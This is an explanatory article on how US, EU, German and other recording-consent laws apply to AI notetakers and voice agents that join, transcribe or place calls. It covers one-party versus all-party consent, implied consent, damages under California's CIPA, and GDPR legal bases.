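# Recording consent rules for AI agents that join, transcribe or place calls

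## What happens when an AI agent records a call, and whose permission is at stake?

Recording consent rules are laws that set out when a person may listen in on, record or transcribe a private conversation, and whose agreement they need first. Some places require only one participant to agree (one-party consent), while others require every participant to agree (all-party consent, often called "two-party consent"). Legislators wrote most of these rules for telephones and tape recorders, at a time when someone had to connect a machine and switch it on to record each call.

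AI agents now routinely do much of this recording. They join video meetings and write the minutes, answer business phone lines, and place calls for people who are not on the line. To do this, the software has to process what everyone says, including people who never chose to use it.

### Four forms of agent

A meeting bot joins an online meeting as a visible participant. According to *What is bot-free meeting recording?* by Wispr Flow, which sells a rival kind of product, the bot gets the calendar invitation, waits in the lobby and, once someone admits it, receives the same audio and video as everyone else. Other companies can rent such bots. Nylas' *What is a notetaker API* describes a service that sends one into a Zoom, Teams or Google Meet call and returns a video file and a transcript with the speakers labelled. Some bots can also speak during the meeting, such as *Jarvis* (2026), a research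 agent for group discussions of academic papers that appears in the attendee list under its own name. Some notetakers don't join as participants and instead draw the audio from the meeting platform through a software connection, as the law firm MoFo explains.

A bot-free notetaker captures the sound on a participant's own device, so no extra name appears in the participant list. Wispr Flow instructs its customers to tell everyone that they are recording, while ScreenApp's *AI Meeting Note Taker* uses the lack of notice as a selling point: "Participants never know you're taking notes unless you tell them." Bussewitz (2026) reported that separate recording devices create the same problem in the Associated Press article *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use*.

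A voice agent holds a spoken conversation itself. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a system that receives speech or other sound, keeps track of the conversation or task, selects a response or action, and produces speech or some other observable result. Some voice agents answer the phone. A pizza chain's use of one is the subject of a federal wiretapping suit, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Others place calls, for example to remind a patient of an appointment or to book a restaurant table for a user. The person who answers did not choose to be called or to talk to a machine.

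In *Overhearing LLM Agents*, Zhu and Callison-Burch (2025) distinguish agents that "overhear" a conversation among people from agents that take part in one. Most notetakers overhear, while voice agents take part. This matters for consent because a meeting can continue with a notetaker's capture switched off, but a voice agent cannot reply without taking in the caller's speech. For a voice agent, the only things left to decide are what it keeps of that speech and who else gets it.

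### The path of the audio

In a hypothetical ten-minute video call, Dana, who sells software, has switched on a notetaker that Dana's employer pays for. Luis, a customer, joins from a laptop, and Luis's colleague Priya dials in by telephone from a car.

The notetaker first captures the call's audio. If it is a bot, the meeting platform sends it the sound of the call, as it does for every participant. If it is bot-free, software on Dana's laptop copies the sound from Dana's microphone and the sound going to the speakers, which includes Luis's and Priya's voices. The notetaker often sends the audio immediately, in short pieces, to a server that the vendor or one of its suppliers runs; MoFo describes cloud-based speech recognition that produces the transcript in real time. Some products instead wait until the user uploads a finished recording.

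Speech recognition turns the sound into words, and a step called diarization sorts the words by speaker. How hard this is depends on how the audio is captured. *Jarvis* relies on a separate audio stream for each participant, so the stream shows who is talking. When people sit around one table, the software has to tell them apart by their voices. The lawyer Chris Pluymers told Bussewitz that many notetakers do this by computing a voiceprint, a numerical profile of a person's voice that can identify them, and then attaching a label such as "Speaker 1". Banks use voiceprints to verify account holders by phone, so a leaked one could do harm beyond the meeting.

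The labelled transcript then goes to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, which writes the summary and the list of tasks. Most of the earlier systems that Zhu and Callison-Burch surveyed transcribed speech first because few language models could process audio directly. Newer models can, so not every agent transcribes first. Xu and colleagues describe voice agents that listen and speak at the same time; one of them, Moshi, has a theoretical delay of about 160 milliseconds. Such a system can begin to interpret a request, or prepare an action, before the speaker finishes the sentence. If Priya talks over an agent's opening announcement, the software may process Priya's words before the announcement ends.

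After the call, the vendor may hold a recording, a transcript, a summary, voiceprints and metadata such as who met and when. The transcript is probably the most consequential. Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told Bussewitz that text is cheaper to store than video and much easier to search. The vendor can keep metadata even after a customer deletes the content. Some companies also train their AI models on customers' recordings and transcripts.

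In *AutoMeet* (2025), a trial of automated minutes in automotive engineering, 38 prospective users rated privacy features from 1 (very important) to 6 (not important). They cared more about starting and stopping the recording easily (average 1.76) and automated removal of personal data (1.87) than about deleting the recording after processing (2.58). They were rating a tool for their own workplace, and someone in Priya's position might well rank the features differently.

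### Where a law might find a recording

In ordinary speech, recording a call means making a copy that outlasts it. By that standard, the recording happens when a file of Luis's voice is saved to disk.

The US federal Wiretap Act, a one-party consent law, uses a different concept. Its text, on the government publications site GovInfo, defines "intercept" as "the aural or other acquisition of the contents" of a communication through a device. Nothing in that definition turns on keeping anything. The relevant moment would then come much earlier, when the software on Dana's laptop or the vendor's server first takes in the words. Arguably it comes again each time a further company obtains them. (An interception may still be lawful, since consent can excuse it.)

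Live transcription that keeps no audio may count as interception, even though it arguably isn't recording in the everyday sense. Granola's *AI meeting transcription* describes a bot-free product that transcribes in real time and never saves audio or video. The contents of the call still pass through a device and come out as text, which looks much like the acquisition that the federal definition covers. The transcript also preserves most of what anyone would want from an audio recording. A vendor's promise to store no audio therefore doesn't settle whether the call was intercepted.

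Timing can also keep a transcription from counting as an interception. *Definition—"Intercept"*, an archived page for prosecutors from the U.S. Department of Justice's Criminal Division, limits the term to acquiring a communication while it takes place. Under that definition, if Dana records the call and uploads the file for transcription the next morning, only the original recording could be an interception.

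Xu and colleagues use the term "commitment boundary" for the point at which a provisional guess about what someone said becomes stored information, a plan or a request the system can carry out. This engineering boundary could be mistaken for the moment of recording, but a consent check there would come too late under a law about acquisition, because the system has to acquire the words before it can guess at them.

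Other laws can apply to later steps. Bussewitz reports that Illinois, for example, requires written notice and informed consent before anyone collects a voiceprint. If the vendor trains AI on the conversation, that can affect whether a court sees the vendor as its customer's tool or as an outsider with its own purposes.

### Whose permission is at stake

Dana is the user. Dana's employer, which put the notetaker to use, is the deployer, and the company that supplies the notetaker is the vendor. Luis and Priya are the other participants. Luis has an account with the vendor from an earlier job. Priya, who has no account and has never seen the vendor's terms, is a non-user participant.

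The roles differ slightly for voice agents. A business that puts an agent on its phone line is the deployer, and it may have no human on the call. The caller is normally a non-user participant. When an agent calls a restaurant for Dana, Dana is the user but isn't on the call.

Where one-party consent applies, Dana's own agreement will often be enough. The law firm Goodwin says in *AI Transcription Tools Under Scrutiny* (2026) that these tools arguably do not break wiretap law in such states. Under an all-party rule, Dana's agreement covers only Dana, even if Dana has accepted the vendor's terms. The rule protects Luis and Priya from being recorded on Dana's decision alone, since they did not switch anything on and may never see the summary. The plaintiff in a pending suit against the notetaker company Otter alleges that he was in the same position, with no Otter account and no say in the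 recording, according to a summary of the complaint by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

*REMORA* (2026) describes a voice-operated memory assistant and starts from the same observation that a store of conversations holds information belonging partly to people other than its user. It therefore treats a visible recording state, reviewable records and reliable deletion as design requirements rather than settings.

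Survey figures fit the pattern of a few people turning on a tool that records many. In a Gallup breakdown published by Voronoi, a data-graphics site, 12% of US employees who use AI at work said they used meeting assistants or transcription tools. KEYT's *AI notetakers have sat in on 1 in 3 US workers' meetings* reports a July 2026 survey of 500 employed US adults, in which 33.4% said a notetaker had been present in their work meetings and another 22.4% could not say whether anyone had recorded them. Of the 167 who had been in a meeting with one, 34.7% said someone had always asked their permission first.

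A law firm commissioned the July survey from an online panel, and the margin of error is about 4.4 points (7.6 for the smaller group). Respondents could report only the notetakers they had noticed, so the survey misses much of the recording done without a visible bot. The two surveys also cover different populations. Vendors' own counts are larger and harder to check. AfroTech reported that Fireflies, which sells a meeting bot, put its users at more than 20 million across 500,000 organizations.

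### Three permissions that people confuse

Suppose that a clinic's voice agent phones Priya about an appointment. Telemarketing and robocall law governs whether the clinic may call her at all, and Priya may have settled that question by giving the clinic her number for this purpose. AI disclosure rules govern whether the agent must say that it is a machine. Several US states have begun to regulate this, and Epstein Becker Green points to new disclosure laws in California and New York. The clinic can meet this duty without Priya's agreement, because it only has to inform her. Recording consent rules govern whether the clinic or its vendor may record what Priya says.

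Meeting one of these requirements does not meet the others. An agent that opens with "I'm an automated assistant calling from the clinic" has told Priya that she is talking to a machine, but not that the call may be recorded. If it says only "This call may be recorded," she hasn't been told that the caller is a machine. Her agreement to reminder calls, given on a form two years ago, covers neither the use of an automated caller nor the recording.

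In meetings, consent to an agent speaking can also be mistaken for consent to its listening. *Jarvis* has a mode in which the agent raises a hand and the group decides whether to let it speak, and the paper describes this as consent to each intervention. The agent has to listen to the discussion to know when to raise its hand, so it keeps listening even if the group turns down every intervention.

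### Notice and consent

Notice means telling participants that a call is being recorded or transcribed. It can be a spoken announcement, an on-screen banner or a bot's name in the attendee list. MoFo observes that the platform and its configuration determine whether, when and how participants are notified. Luis can see a banner on a laptop, but only a spoken notice would be useful to Priya, who is on the telephone.

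Express consent is agreement given in words or by a deliberate act, such as saying yes or clicking a button to agree. Implied consent is agreement inferred from conduct, typically from staying on the call after notice. *Jarvis* relies on implied consent. Following what it calls the norm for AI notetakers, it treats participants as consenting if they join the meeting after the agent has been disclosed. That inference depends on how good the notice was. It is weak for Priya, who saw no attendee list, and weaker than it looks for an employee who cannot easily leave a meeting with the boss.

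Consent also has to come in time. According to one lawyer at Epstein Becker Green, "consent obtained after recording begins is no consent at all." The principle goes back to *Javier v. Assurance IQ*, a case about a website that started collecting data before the visitor agreed, and lawyers now apply it to AI tools on calls. The way many notetakers start makes timely consent difficult. MoFo says the host enables the tool and it begins working once participants join, so if Luis is asked for permission thirty seconds into Dana's call, the tool has already been running for thirty seconds without his consent. If Priya dials in four minutes after that, someone has to repeat the request.

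## What do one-party and all-party consent laws require in the United States?

Federal law requires the consent of one participant to record a call, while between nine and fourteen states, depending on the count, require every participant's consent. A call has to comply with both federal and state law, so an employee's consent can satisfy the federal rule and still leave the employer in breach of a state one.

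### The federal rule

The Wiretap Act's consent rule is section 2511(2)(d) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023). It allows a private person to intercept a call if that person is a party to it, or if "one of the parties to the communication has given prior consent". The person who consents need not be the one who intercepts, so if a participant switches on an AI notetaker before the call starts, that participant's consent can cover the vendor too. Anyone who intercepts a call without such consent faces up to five years in prison. *Privacy*, the Congressional Research Service's overview of the federal wiretap statutes, also lists a maximum fine of $250,000, or $500,000 for an organization, and civil liability for damages and attorneys' fees.

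Consent does not protect someone who intercepts a call "for the purpose of committing any criminal or tortious act". A tort is a civil wrong, such as fraud or invasion of privacy. If Dana records Luis to blackmail him, Dana's own consent is not a defence.

If the only wrong is recording Luis without the consent state law required, the recording is not a federal crime under *Sussman v. American Broadcasting Companies*, a 1999 decision by the federal appeals court for the western states. A plaintiff has to show that the recorder meant to do something further and unlawful with the conversation. Otherwise, every breach of a state all-party law would also be a federal crime.

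Federal permission does not override a stricter state law. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the California Supreme Court rejected the brokerage's argument that it did. The court relied on its 1974 decision in *People v. Conklin*, where it had reviewed the Wiretap Act's history and found that Congress meant to let states adopt stricter rules but not looser ones.

### California's three recording sections

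Three sections of the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) matter most for calls, and one call can breach more than one of them.

California's general all-party rule, *Penal Code section 632* (as reproduced by Public.Law), prohibits using an electronic amplifying or recording device to eavesdrop on or record a "confidential communication" without the consent of all parties. It applies to conversations in person and to those by telephone "or other device, except a radio", which seems broad enough to cover a video meeting. A communication is confidential if the circumstances reasonably indicate that any party wants it to stay among the parties, unless the parties may reasonably expect someone to overhear or record it. In *Flanagan v. Flanagan* (2002), the California Supreme Court made that expectation the test, so a routine call about software prices can be confidential.

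Section 632 also exempts "an individual known by all parties" to be overhearing or recording. This covers a stenographer sitting at the table but probably not a meeting bot, because the same subsection lists individuals separately from companies and other legal entities. Still, anyone who has noticed the bot's name in the attendee list will find it hard to claim that they expected no recording.

According to Public.Law's *Penal Code section 631*, the section forbids tapping a telephone line, or willfully reading or learning the contents of a message in transit, without the consent of all parties. It also applies to anyone who uses what an eavesdropper learned or who "aids, agrees with, employs, or conspires with" an eavesdropper. The section applies even if the communication is not confidential and, like the federal definition of interception, even if no file is stored. The Reporters Committee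 for Freedom of the Press, in its guide for journalists, describes the section as a rule against third parties. Dana's employer is therefore at risk mainly through the aiding clause, and only if a court treats the vendor as a third party to the call.

Section 632.7 covers calls on mobile and cordless phones, whether or not the conversation is confidential. The legislature added it in 1992, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA)*. The text in Justia's *2023 California Code* forbids anyone to intercept or receive a call and intentionally record it without the consent of all parties, if at least one of the phones is mobile or cordless. For some years it was unclear whether this applied to the people on the call or only to outsiders. In *Smith v. LoanMe* (2021), the California Supreme Court concluded that the section "prohibits parties as well as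 nonparties" from recording without everyone's consent, as quoted by the law firm Severson & Werson.

Internet calls are not on the list of pairings. Luis is using a laptop, not a mobile or cordless phone, so a suit over his side of the meeting would have to rest on section 632 or 631. Priya is calling the meeting's dial-in number from a mobile phone, which is much closer to the listed pairings. Two people in the same meeting may therefore have different claims because they joined on different equipment.

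Storing only one side of a call may not avoid liability either. According to the Reporters Committee, a California appeals court held in *Gruber v. Yelp* (2020) that a "one-way recording", on which the other person can't be heard, could still violate the state's eavesdropping law, including its provision for mobile and cordless phones. That ruling could also apply to a notetaker that keeps Dana's words and discards Luis's.

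### What a violation costs

*Penal Code section 637.2* (Public.Law) allows a person injured by a violation to sue for the greater of $5,000 per violation or three times their actual damages, and they don't have to show any actual damages. Tripled damages exceed the fixed sum only when actual damages are above about $1,667, which will be rare for a recorded sales call.

The words "per violation" are fairly new. Justia's *2015 California Code* (2015) gives the amount as $5,000, without those words. Advocate Magazine's *Down, but not out*, an article for lawyers, interprets the current figure as $5,000 for each recorded call and warns that damages for a company that records all its calls automatically "can be staggering". A company that sets an AI notetaker to join every meeting has the same kind of policy.

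Violating section 632 is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $2,500, imprisonment, or both for a first violation. The maximum fine rises to $10,000 for someone with an earlier conviction under the related sections. No one can use the unlawful recording as evidence, except to prove the violation, so an employer that records calls to protect itself in disputes could be unable to use them.

### What SB 690 changed

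California's 2026 amendment to CIPA does not make call recording less risky, because it concerns a different part of the act, section 638.51, which covers pen registers and trap-and-trace devices. These devices log whom a line contacts, or who contacts it, without capturing what anyone says. Plaintiffs had been using the section to sue over ordinary website cookies and tracking pixels. WilmerHale's *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law* (2026) reports that the legislature passed the amendment, Senate Bill 690, on August 28 without a vote against, and that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30.

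SB 690 ends private lawsuits under section 638.51 over conduct on websites, online applications and mobile apps, and leaves enforcement to the state attorney general. According to Fenwick's *California Legislature Passes SB 690, Narrowing Private Rights of Action Under CIPA* (2026), it takes effect on January 1, 2027 and also applies to pending claims in suits filed on or after January 1, 2025. The bill amends only section 637.2, which governs who may sue. It does not change the rules in sections 631, 632 and 632.7 or the $5,000 in statutory damages.

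An earlier draft of SB 690 would have exempted anything done for a "commercial business purpose" from private suits under all three recording sections, and a company using an AI notetaker for routine sales calls would have had a strong argument that it qualified. Goodwin's *California Curbs CIPA "Pen Register" Suits* (2026) recounts that this version passed the state Senate 35–0 in June 2025 and then stalled in the Assembly. *SB 690* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis that accompanied the narrowing, explains that the committee found the broad exemption too blunt, because pen register suits typically concerned "seemingly innocuous technical violations", whereas cases under sections 631 and 632 often involved serious intrusions on privacy. Ortiz's *How Silicon Valley used Main Street's outrage against California privacy law* (2026) criticizes even the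 narrow law, reporting that a measure presented as relief for small businesses also shields large technology companies.

The reform may push more litigation toward the recording sections. Pan, Kiefer and Landis (2026), in *Newsom Signs SB 690 as Privacy Plaintiffs Shift to New Theories*, report that plaintiffs' firms are moving to section 631 and the federal Wiretap Act. They add that section 631 is harder to use against website trackers, because the plaintiff must show that someone intercepted the contents of a communication in transit. That is much easier to show in a case about a notetaker, because its product is the contents. In his signing letter, Newsom urged the legislature to revisit other parts of CIPA. Pan and colleagues take him to mean the wiretapping provision, so the law could change again.

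### The other all-party states

The statutes of nine states generally require the consent or knowledge of every participant in a phone or in-person conversation: California, Florida, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts, Montana, New Hampshire, Pennsylvania and Washington. Popular lists go out of date as legislatures amend these laws, so the state-law citations appended to the Congressional Research Service overview are useful.

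The nine all-party states have different requirements. Florida, Maryland and Pennsylvania require the prior consent of all parties. Massachusetts prohibits secret recording, Illinois prohibits surreptitious recording of private conversations, and Montana prohibits recording with a hidden device without everyone's knowledge. In those last three states, a recording that everyone knows about is much easier to defend than a secret one, even if nobody has explicitly agreed to it. Using a bot-free notetaker without telling the other participants is close to the kind of recording those legislatures meant to prohibit.

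Five more states appear on some lists and not on others, because the answer depends on a further fact.

| State | One participant's consent is enough for | It is not enough for |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada | In-person conversations | Telephone calls |
| Oregon | Telephone calls | In-person conversations and video meetings, where the recorder must inform everyone |
| Connecticut | Avoiding criminal liability | Avoiding a civil suit over a recorded telephone call |
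| Michigan | A recording that a participant makes | A recording that an outsider makes |
| Delaware | The state wiretap statute | A separate privacy offence, which requires all parties' consent |

The number of all-party states is nine without these five and fourteen with them, and neither count is wrong. In Nevada and Michigan, the wording of the statute does not settle the matter, so the rule comes from court decisions: *Lane v. Allstate* (1998) for telephone calls in Nevada and *Sullivan v. Gray* (1982) for participants in Michigan. Delaware has two conflicting statutes.

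A lookup table with one entry per state is too crude for an AI agent. In Oregon, the rules for a conversation depend on whether it takes place by telephone or on video. In Michigan, they depend on who is recording, and with a notetaker that could be Dana or the vendor.

### What counts as consent

Even in all-party states, the recorder rarely needs the other parties to agree aloud. In *Kearney*, the California Supreme Court said that a business complies with section 632 if it tells the client at the outset that it is recording the call. Section 632 covers confidential communications, and a client who has heard the announcement can't reasonably expect that nobody is recording, so the call is no longer confidential.

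This reasoning doesn't apply to section 632.7, which covers calls to and from mobile phones whether or not they are confidential, so the issue there is consent itself. Advocate Magazine's article treats staying on the line as enough for consent under both sections if the company adequately discloses the recording and gives people time to consent. An agent that announces the recording and goes straight into its first question has arguably not given them that time.

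Federal law also accepts implied consent, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *1055. Exceptions to the Prohibitions*, an archived page of its manual for prosecutors. For consent to be implied, the surrounding circumstances must show that the party "knowingly agreed to the surveillance", according to *1054. Exceptions to the Prohibitions*, a companion page on recordings by law enforcement.

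Some states specify how to notify people of a recording or obtain their consent. In Washington, a party obtains consent by announcing to everyone else, in any reasonably effective manner, that recording is about to begin, and the recording must include the announcement. Connecticut's civil statute accepts written consent, consent given at the start of the recording, a recorded verbal notification, or a tone that repeats about every fifteen seconds. A notetaker that starts recording only after the announcement would fail Washington's requirement, even though this design seems more cautious. It is safer there to announce the recording, start it, and then repeat the announcement so that the file contains it.

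California has been less clear about tones. In *Smith v. LoanMe, Inc.*, the lender played a beep during the call, and the trial court listened to the recording and found that the beep gave Smith adequate notice. The California Supreme Court's opinion, by Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye, describes that finding but does not rule on it. The court sent the question back to the Court of Appeal (Troutman Pepper, 2021). Many people today have probably never learned what a periodic beep on a phone line means, so a voice agent in California has little reason to rely on one when it can say that the call is being recorded.

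The most generous reading of implied consent comes from *Rojas v. HSBC*. Dalia Rojas's daughter worked at an HSBC call centre and phoned her from work, and the bank's system recorded every call. In an earlier decision in the case, the California Court of Appeal (2018) counted 317 recorded conversations, all private and none about the bank's business. HR Dive reports that the bank cited Rojas's own HSBC cardholder agreement, which said it could listen to and record calls between her and its representatives, and that the trial court inferred her consent from that language.

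In 2023 the Court of Appeal upheld the finding of implied consent. Bloomberg Law's *HSBC Beats Lawsuit Over Recording of Worker's Personal Calls* (2023) notes that the judges were divided and that the finding defeated her claims under both CIPA sections. As Justia's *Rojas v. HSBC Card Services Inc* summarizes it, the appeals court decided that substantial evidence supported the trial judge's finding. A different judge could have found otherwise on similar facts, so the ruling does not mean that a vendor's terms of service bind everyone who has ever accepted them, including Luis, who has an old account. The court also warned that full-time recording without adequate notice "creates conditions ripe for potential liability". The case does not help a vendor that records Priya, who has accepted nobody's terms.

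The word "may" in the familiar notice "this call may be recorded" leaves open whether anyone is recording. *Kearney* instead describes telling the client that the call is being recorded, or that the company has a policy of recording such calls. A business that records every call has no good reason to be vague about it. The notice also doesn't identify who is listening. A caller will probably assume the business is keeping a recording for training or disputes, and may not know that another company's AI is transcribing the conversation live. If implied consent depends on knowing agreement, it is hard to see how it could extend to a recipient nobody mentioned. "We record and transcribe this call using an AI service" takes about three seconds to say and leaves much less room to contest consent.

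### Which state's law governs

In *Kearney*, brokers at Salomon Smith Barney's Atlanta office recorded phone calls with clients in California without telling them. Georgia law allowed this because one party consented, but California law did not. The trial court dismissed the case and the Court of Appeal agreed, worrying about a "legalistic 'gotcha'" in which a firm follows its own state's law and a client sues under another's.

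The California Supreme Court used governmental interest analysis. Under this method, a court first checks whether the two states' laws differ, then whether each state has a real interest in applying its own law to the facts. If both do, it chooses the law of the state whose interest would suffer more if the other state's law applied. The judges are not supposed to decide which state has the better policy.

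California's law prevailed fairly easily under that test. If firms with out-of-state offices could record Californians freely, the law would give Californians little protection, and local companies that had to obey it would be at a disadvantage. Georgia stood to lose much less, because applying California law would harm no privacy interest that Georgia protects and would affect only calls with California clients. The Atlanta office could still record those calls if it told the clients at the start.

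The court let the plaintiffs seek an order against future recording but not damages for calls the brokerage had already recorded, because before the ruling a firm could reasonably have been unsure which law applied. Two decades later, a company that records Californians can hardly claim the same uncertainty.

*Kearney* binds California's courts, but a court in another state applies its own method and might give more weight to where the recording took place. The decision's reasoning also rests on protecting California residents while they are in California. If the positions were reversed, with Dana recording from Los Angeles and Luis listening in Atlanta, the balance of interests would be different, and *Kearney* does not resolve that case. The brokerage also knew its clients' addresses, so the decision does not help with an AI agent that has to guess where a caller is, as agents often do.

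For a company with calls in many states, the cautious approach is to follow the strictest rule that could apply based on any participant's location. This usually takes one sentence at the start of the call.

### One call, and a thousand

Suppose Dana calls Luis from a landline in Atlanta. Luis answers on a mobile phone in Sacramento, and Dana's notetaker records the call without any announcement. Federal law permits this because Dana consented beforehand and has no unlawful purpose, and Georgia law also permits it. Under *Kearney*, a California court would probably apply California law, and section 632.7 would then cover the call even if nothing in it was confidential. Luis could claim $5,000 without showing any loss.

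Dana's employer has turned on the notetaker for the whole sales team, which makes 1,000 such calls. If each recorded call is one violation, the legal exposure depends on how many calls reach California and how many people heard a notice.

| 1,000 calls from Georgia | Violations | Exposure at $5,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| All to California, no announcement | 1,000 | $5,000,000 |
| One in eight to California, no announcement | 125 | $625,000 |
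| All to California, announcement fails on 2% of calls | 20 | $100,000 |

Plaintiffs could claim these amounts, but a court might award much less, or the parties might settle for much less. The first figure could also double if Priya joins each call from her own phone in California, because she would then have a claim of her own. At the same rate, the 317 calls in *Rojas* would have come to $1,585,000 if the court had not found implied consent.

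## How do recording rules differ in other countries?

Outside the United States, whether a recording is lawful often depends on more than how many people consented. In the European Union, Dana's employer needs a legal basis for handling what people say, and consent is only one possible basis. If someone on the call is in Germany, criminal law may also require that person's permission. The United Kingdom and Canada let a participant record a call in secret but expect much more openness from a business.

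### Confidentiality of calls in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive 2002/58/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002), usually called the ePrivacy Directive, protects the confidentiality of communications over public networks and services. Article 5(1) requires member states to prohibit listening, tapping, storage and other interception "by persons other than users, without the consent of the users concerned". A user is a natural person using the service, so this rule does not stop Luis from recording his own call. An outsider needs the consent of "the users", which is plural, so if a court regarded a notetaker vendor as an outsider, Dana's consent alone would probably not be enough.

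Article 5(2) allows business recording only if the law authorises it and its purpose is to provide evidence of a commercial transaction or other business communication. Recording a telephone order fits easily. A summary that reminds Dana to send a brochure fits less well, and training an AI model on the call doesn't fit at all.

The directive does not restrict recording by participants, so whether they may record secretly depends on national law. Dutch law generally allows it. France makes it a crime to record private or confidential speech without the speaker's consent, but presumes consent if the recording is made openly and nobody who could object does so. Switzerland, which is outside the EU, has a specific offence for participants who record a non-public conversation without the others' consent, punishable by up to one year in prison.

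### The GDPR and its six legal bases

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to businesses whether or not they take part in the call. It exempts people who handle personal data for purely personal or household purposes. Otherwise, the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to use the data, needs one of six legal bases: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or legitimate interests that the person's own interests do not outweigh. For Dana's notetaker, the controller is normally Dana's employer.

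Consent is sometimes the wrong legal basis for recording. For example, EU law requires investment firms to record phone calls about client orders, and a client cannot end that obligation by withdrawing consent. The January 2026 guidance *AI voice transcription*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), lists a contract, legitimate interests and consent among the possible legal bases for ordinary transcription.

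*Tätigkeitsbericht 2025*, the annual report of BayLDA, Bavaria's data protection authority for the private sector, covers companies' questions about transcribing video meetings. Consent was often impractical, especially at work, where employees may not feel free to refuse. Most questions therefore concerned legitimate interests, which a company can rely on only after weighing its purpose against the interests of the people on the call.

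That weighing includes whether the company needs a transcript at all. According to BayLDA, leaving transcription on permanently usually goes too far, and a company should consider whether handwritten notes or a short record of decisions would do. These may not be enough for a long and complex meeting, an international team or a participant who needs captions. The authority favours live captions that nobody stores. On this view, a notetaker that joins every meeting on Dana's calendar by default would be hard to defend.

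A vendor also cannot avoid the GDPR by promising to keep no audio. BayLDA considers transcription to be processing of personal data even if nobody stores a recording, because a text-only product still has to handle the sound briefly.

### Withdrawing consent, or objecting

If the legal basis is consent, a person can withdraw it at any time under Article 7 of the regulation, as reproduced in GDPR.eu's *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)*. Withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing was, and the controller must be able to prove that the person agreed. If Luis consented by clicking a button, he should not have to email the vendor's support desk to withdraw.

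Anything the notetaker did before Luis withdrew his consent remains lawful, but keeping his words afterwards is further processing and needs its own legal basis. The European Commission's *What if somebody withdraws their consent* gives the example of a newsletter subscriber who unsubscribes after a year. The company must then delete all the personal data it collected for the newsletter, including any profile it built. By the same reasoning, Dana's employer would have to delete Luis's part of the transcript unless it had another legal basis for keeping it.

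If the company relies on legitimate interests, Luis has no consent to withdraw, but he can object. In most settings he would give reasons based on his own situation, and the company would weigh the interests again. But for live transcription, BayLDA says the company must stop processing a person's data as soon as they object, and may have to remove or anonymise what it has already captured.

A notetaker therefore needs a working stop control under either basis. If the meeting platform supplies a separate audio stream for each participant, the software could drop only Luis's stream. If Luis is sharing a conference-room microphone with three colleagues, the software probably has to stop altogether. Even with separate streams, the software may still capture Dana repeating what Luis said.

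### Joining after a warning is not consent

In the US, staying on a call after an announcement often counts as consent. Spain's supervisory authority, the AEPD, rejects a close equivalent in its guidance *AI Voice Transcription (II)*. The guidance cites an enforcement case in which the authority did not accept that people had consented merely by joining a session after a warning that "by joining they give their consent". Covington's *Spain's Supervisory Authority Issues New Guidance on AI-Based Voice Transcription* dates the guidance to April 20, 2026. *Jarvis*, the research agent that treats joining after disclosure as consent, would face the same objection in Spain if consent were its legal basis.

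The AEPD also limits consent to one session, so consent to one meeting does not cover the next. The system must switch recording off automatically when the session ends. Participants should receive the relevant information beforehand and a continuing signal during recording, such as an on-screen notice, a light or a periodic tone. The tone can't replace the information given beforehand.

European data protection law also covers transcript accuracy, which US wiretap statutes do not address. AEPD gives the example of software that hears the surname "Schindler" and writes "Hitler". The controller has to correct such errors without undue delay, and because they are foreseeable, it should have a way to catch them before anyone complains. Participants can also request access to their data. A company may not refuse simply because other people appear in the same transcript, although it may need to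 mask what those people said.

Vendors that train AI on customers' calls take on duties of their own. If a vendor retrains its system for its own purposes, AEPD treats it as a controller that needs a separate legal basis, and participants must know in advance if people will listen to their conversation as part of that work. The authority also warns that features which detect emotions face strict rules and may be illegal under the EU's AI Act. (Article 50 of that act separately requires some AI systems to disclose that they are machines.)

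The GDPR has stricter rules for biometric data used to identify someone, but BayLDA does not think ordinary transcription normally triggers them, because the software can sort speech by speaker without establishing who anyone is. A notetaker that recognises a participant's voice from one meeting to the next would be much harder to exempt.

These rules may change. The Council of the EU announced on October 21 in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that member states' governments had agreed a negotiating position on simplifying data protection and privacy law. Four days later, the European Parliament had not settled its own position (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*), so the proposal was not yet law.

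### Section 201 of the German Criminal Code

Germany requires every speaker's permission to record a private conversation. The Bavarian Interior Ministry's *Vorschriften aus dem Strafgesetzbuch (StGB), über die zu belehren ist* (2024) reproduces section 201 of the Criminal Code, which prohibits making a sound recording of another person's non-public speech without authority. Using such a recording or giving a third party access to it is also an offence. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, or five for a public official. Attempts are also punishable, and the authorities may confiscate the equipment. They prosecute only if the injured person asks them to, unless the offender is a public official.

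German law does not exempt participants who record their own conversations, so Dana's own consent is no defence to recording Luis. Recording openly is not a complete defence either. Cross Channel Lawyers' *Recording phone or video calls without all-party consent is a criminal offence* warns journalists that section 201 covers open as well as covert recording. Consent can be inferred from conduct under German law, so someone who hears a clear announcement and keeps talking may have consented, but a spoken yes is much harder to dispute.

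Most business meetings are non-public. *Faktische Öffentlichkeit bei einer Videoaufnahme einer polizeilichen Personenkontrolle* (2024), a court decision about a video of a police identity check, defines non-public speech as remarks that are not addressed to the general public and that people outside a limited circle cannot readily hear. The speaker's wishes, the purpose of the conversation and the speaker's control over who can hear it all matter. An invitation-only video call about software prices would meet that definition even if nobody said anything secret.

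Section 201 applies less clearly to a notetaker that transcribes live and saves no audio. Unlike the US federal rule, the main German offence requires recording onto a sound medium, and a text file isn't one. A prosecutor could argue that audio held briefly in memory meets this requirement. In a January paper on transcribing conversations, GDD (2026), a German association of data protection professionals, takes the cautious view that companies must satisfy both the GDPR and section 201.

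A recording must satisfy the GDPR and criminal law separately. Dana's employer might show that its legitimate interest in accurate minutes outweighs Luis's interests, which would give it a legal basis under the GDPR. But it still wouldn't have Luis's permission to record his voice, so the recording could be a crime. In June, GDD (2026) published a template for workplace agreements on AI transcription, with separate parts on criminal law, on objections and an "emergency stop", and on bots that outsiders bring to a meeting.

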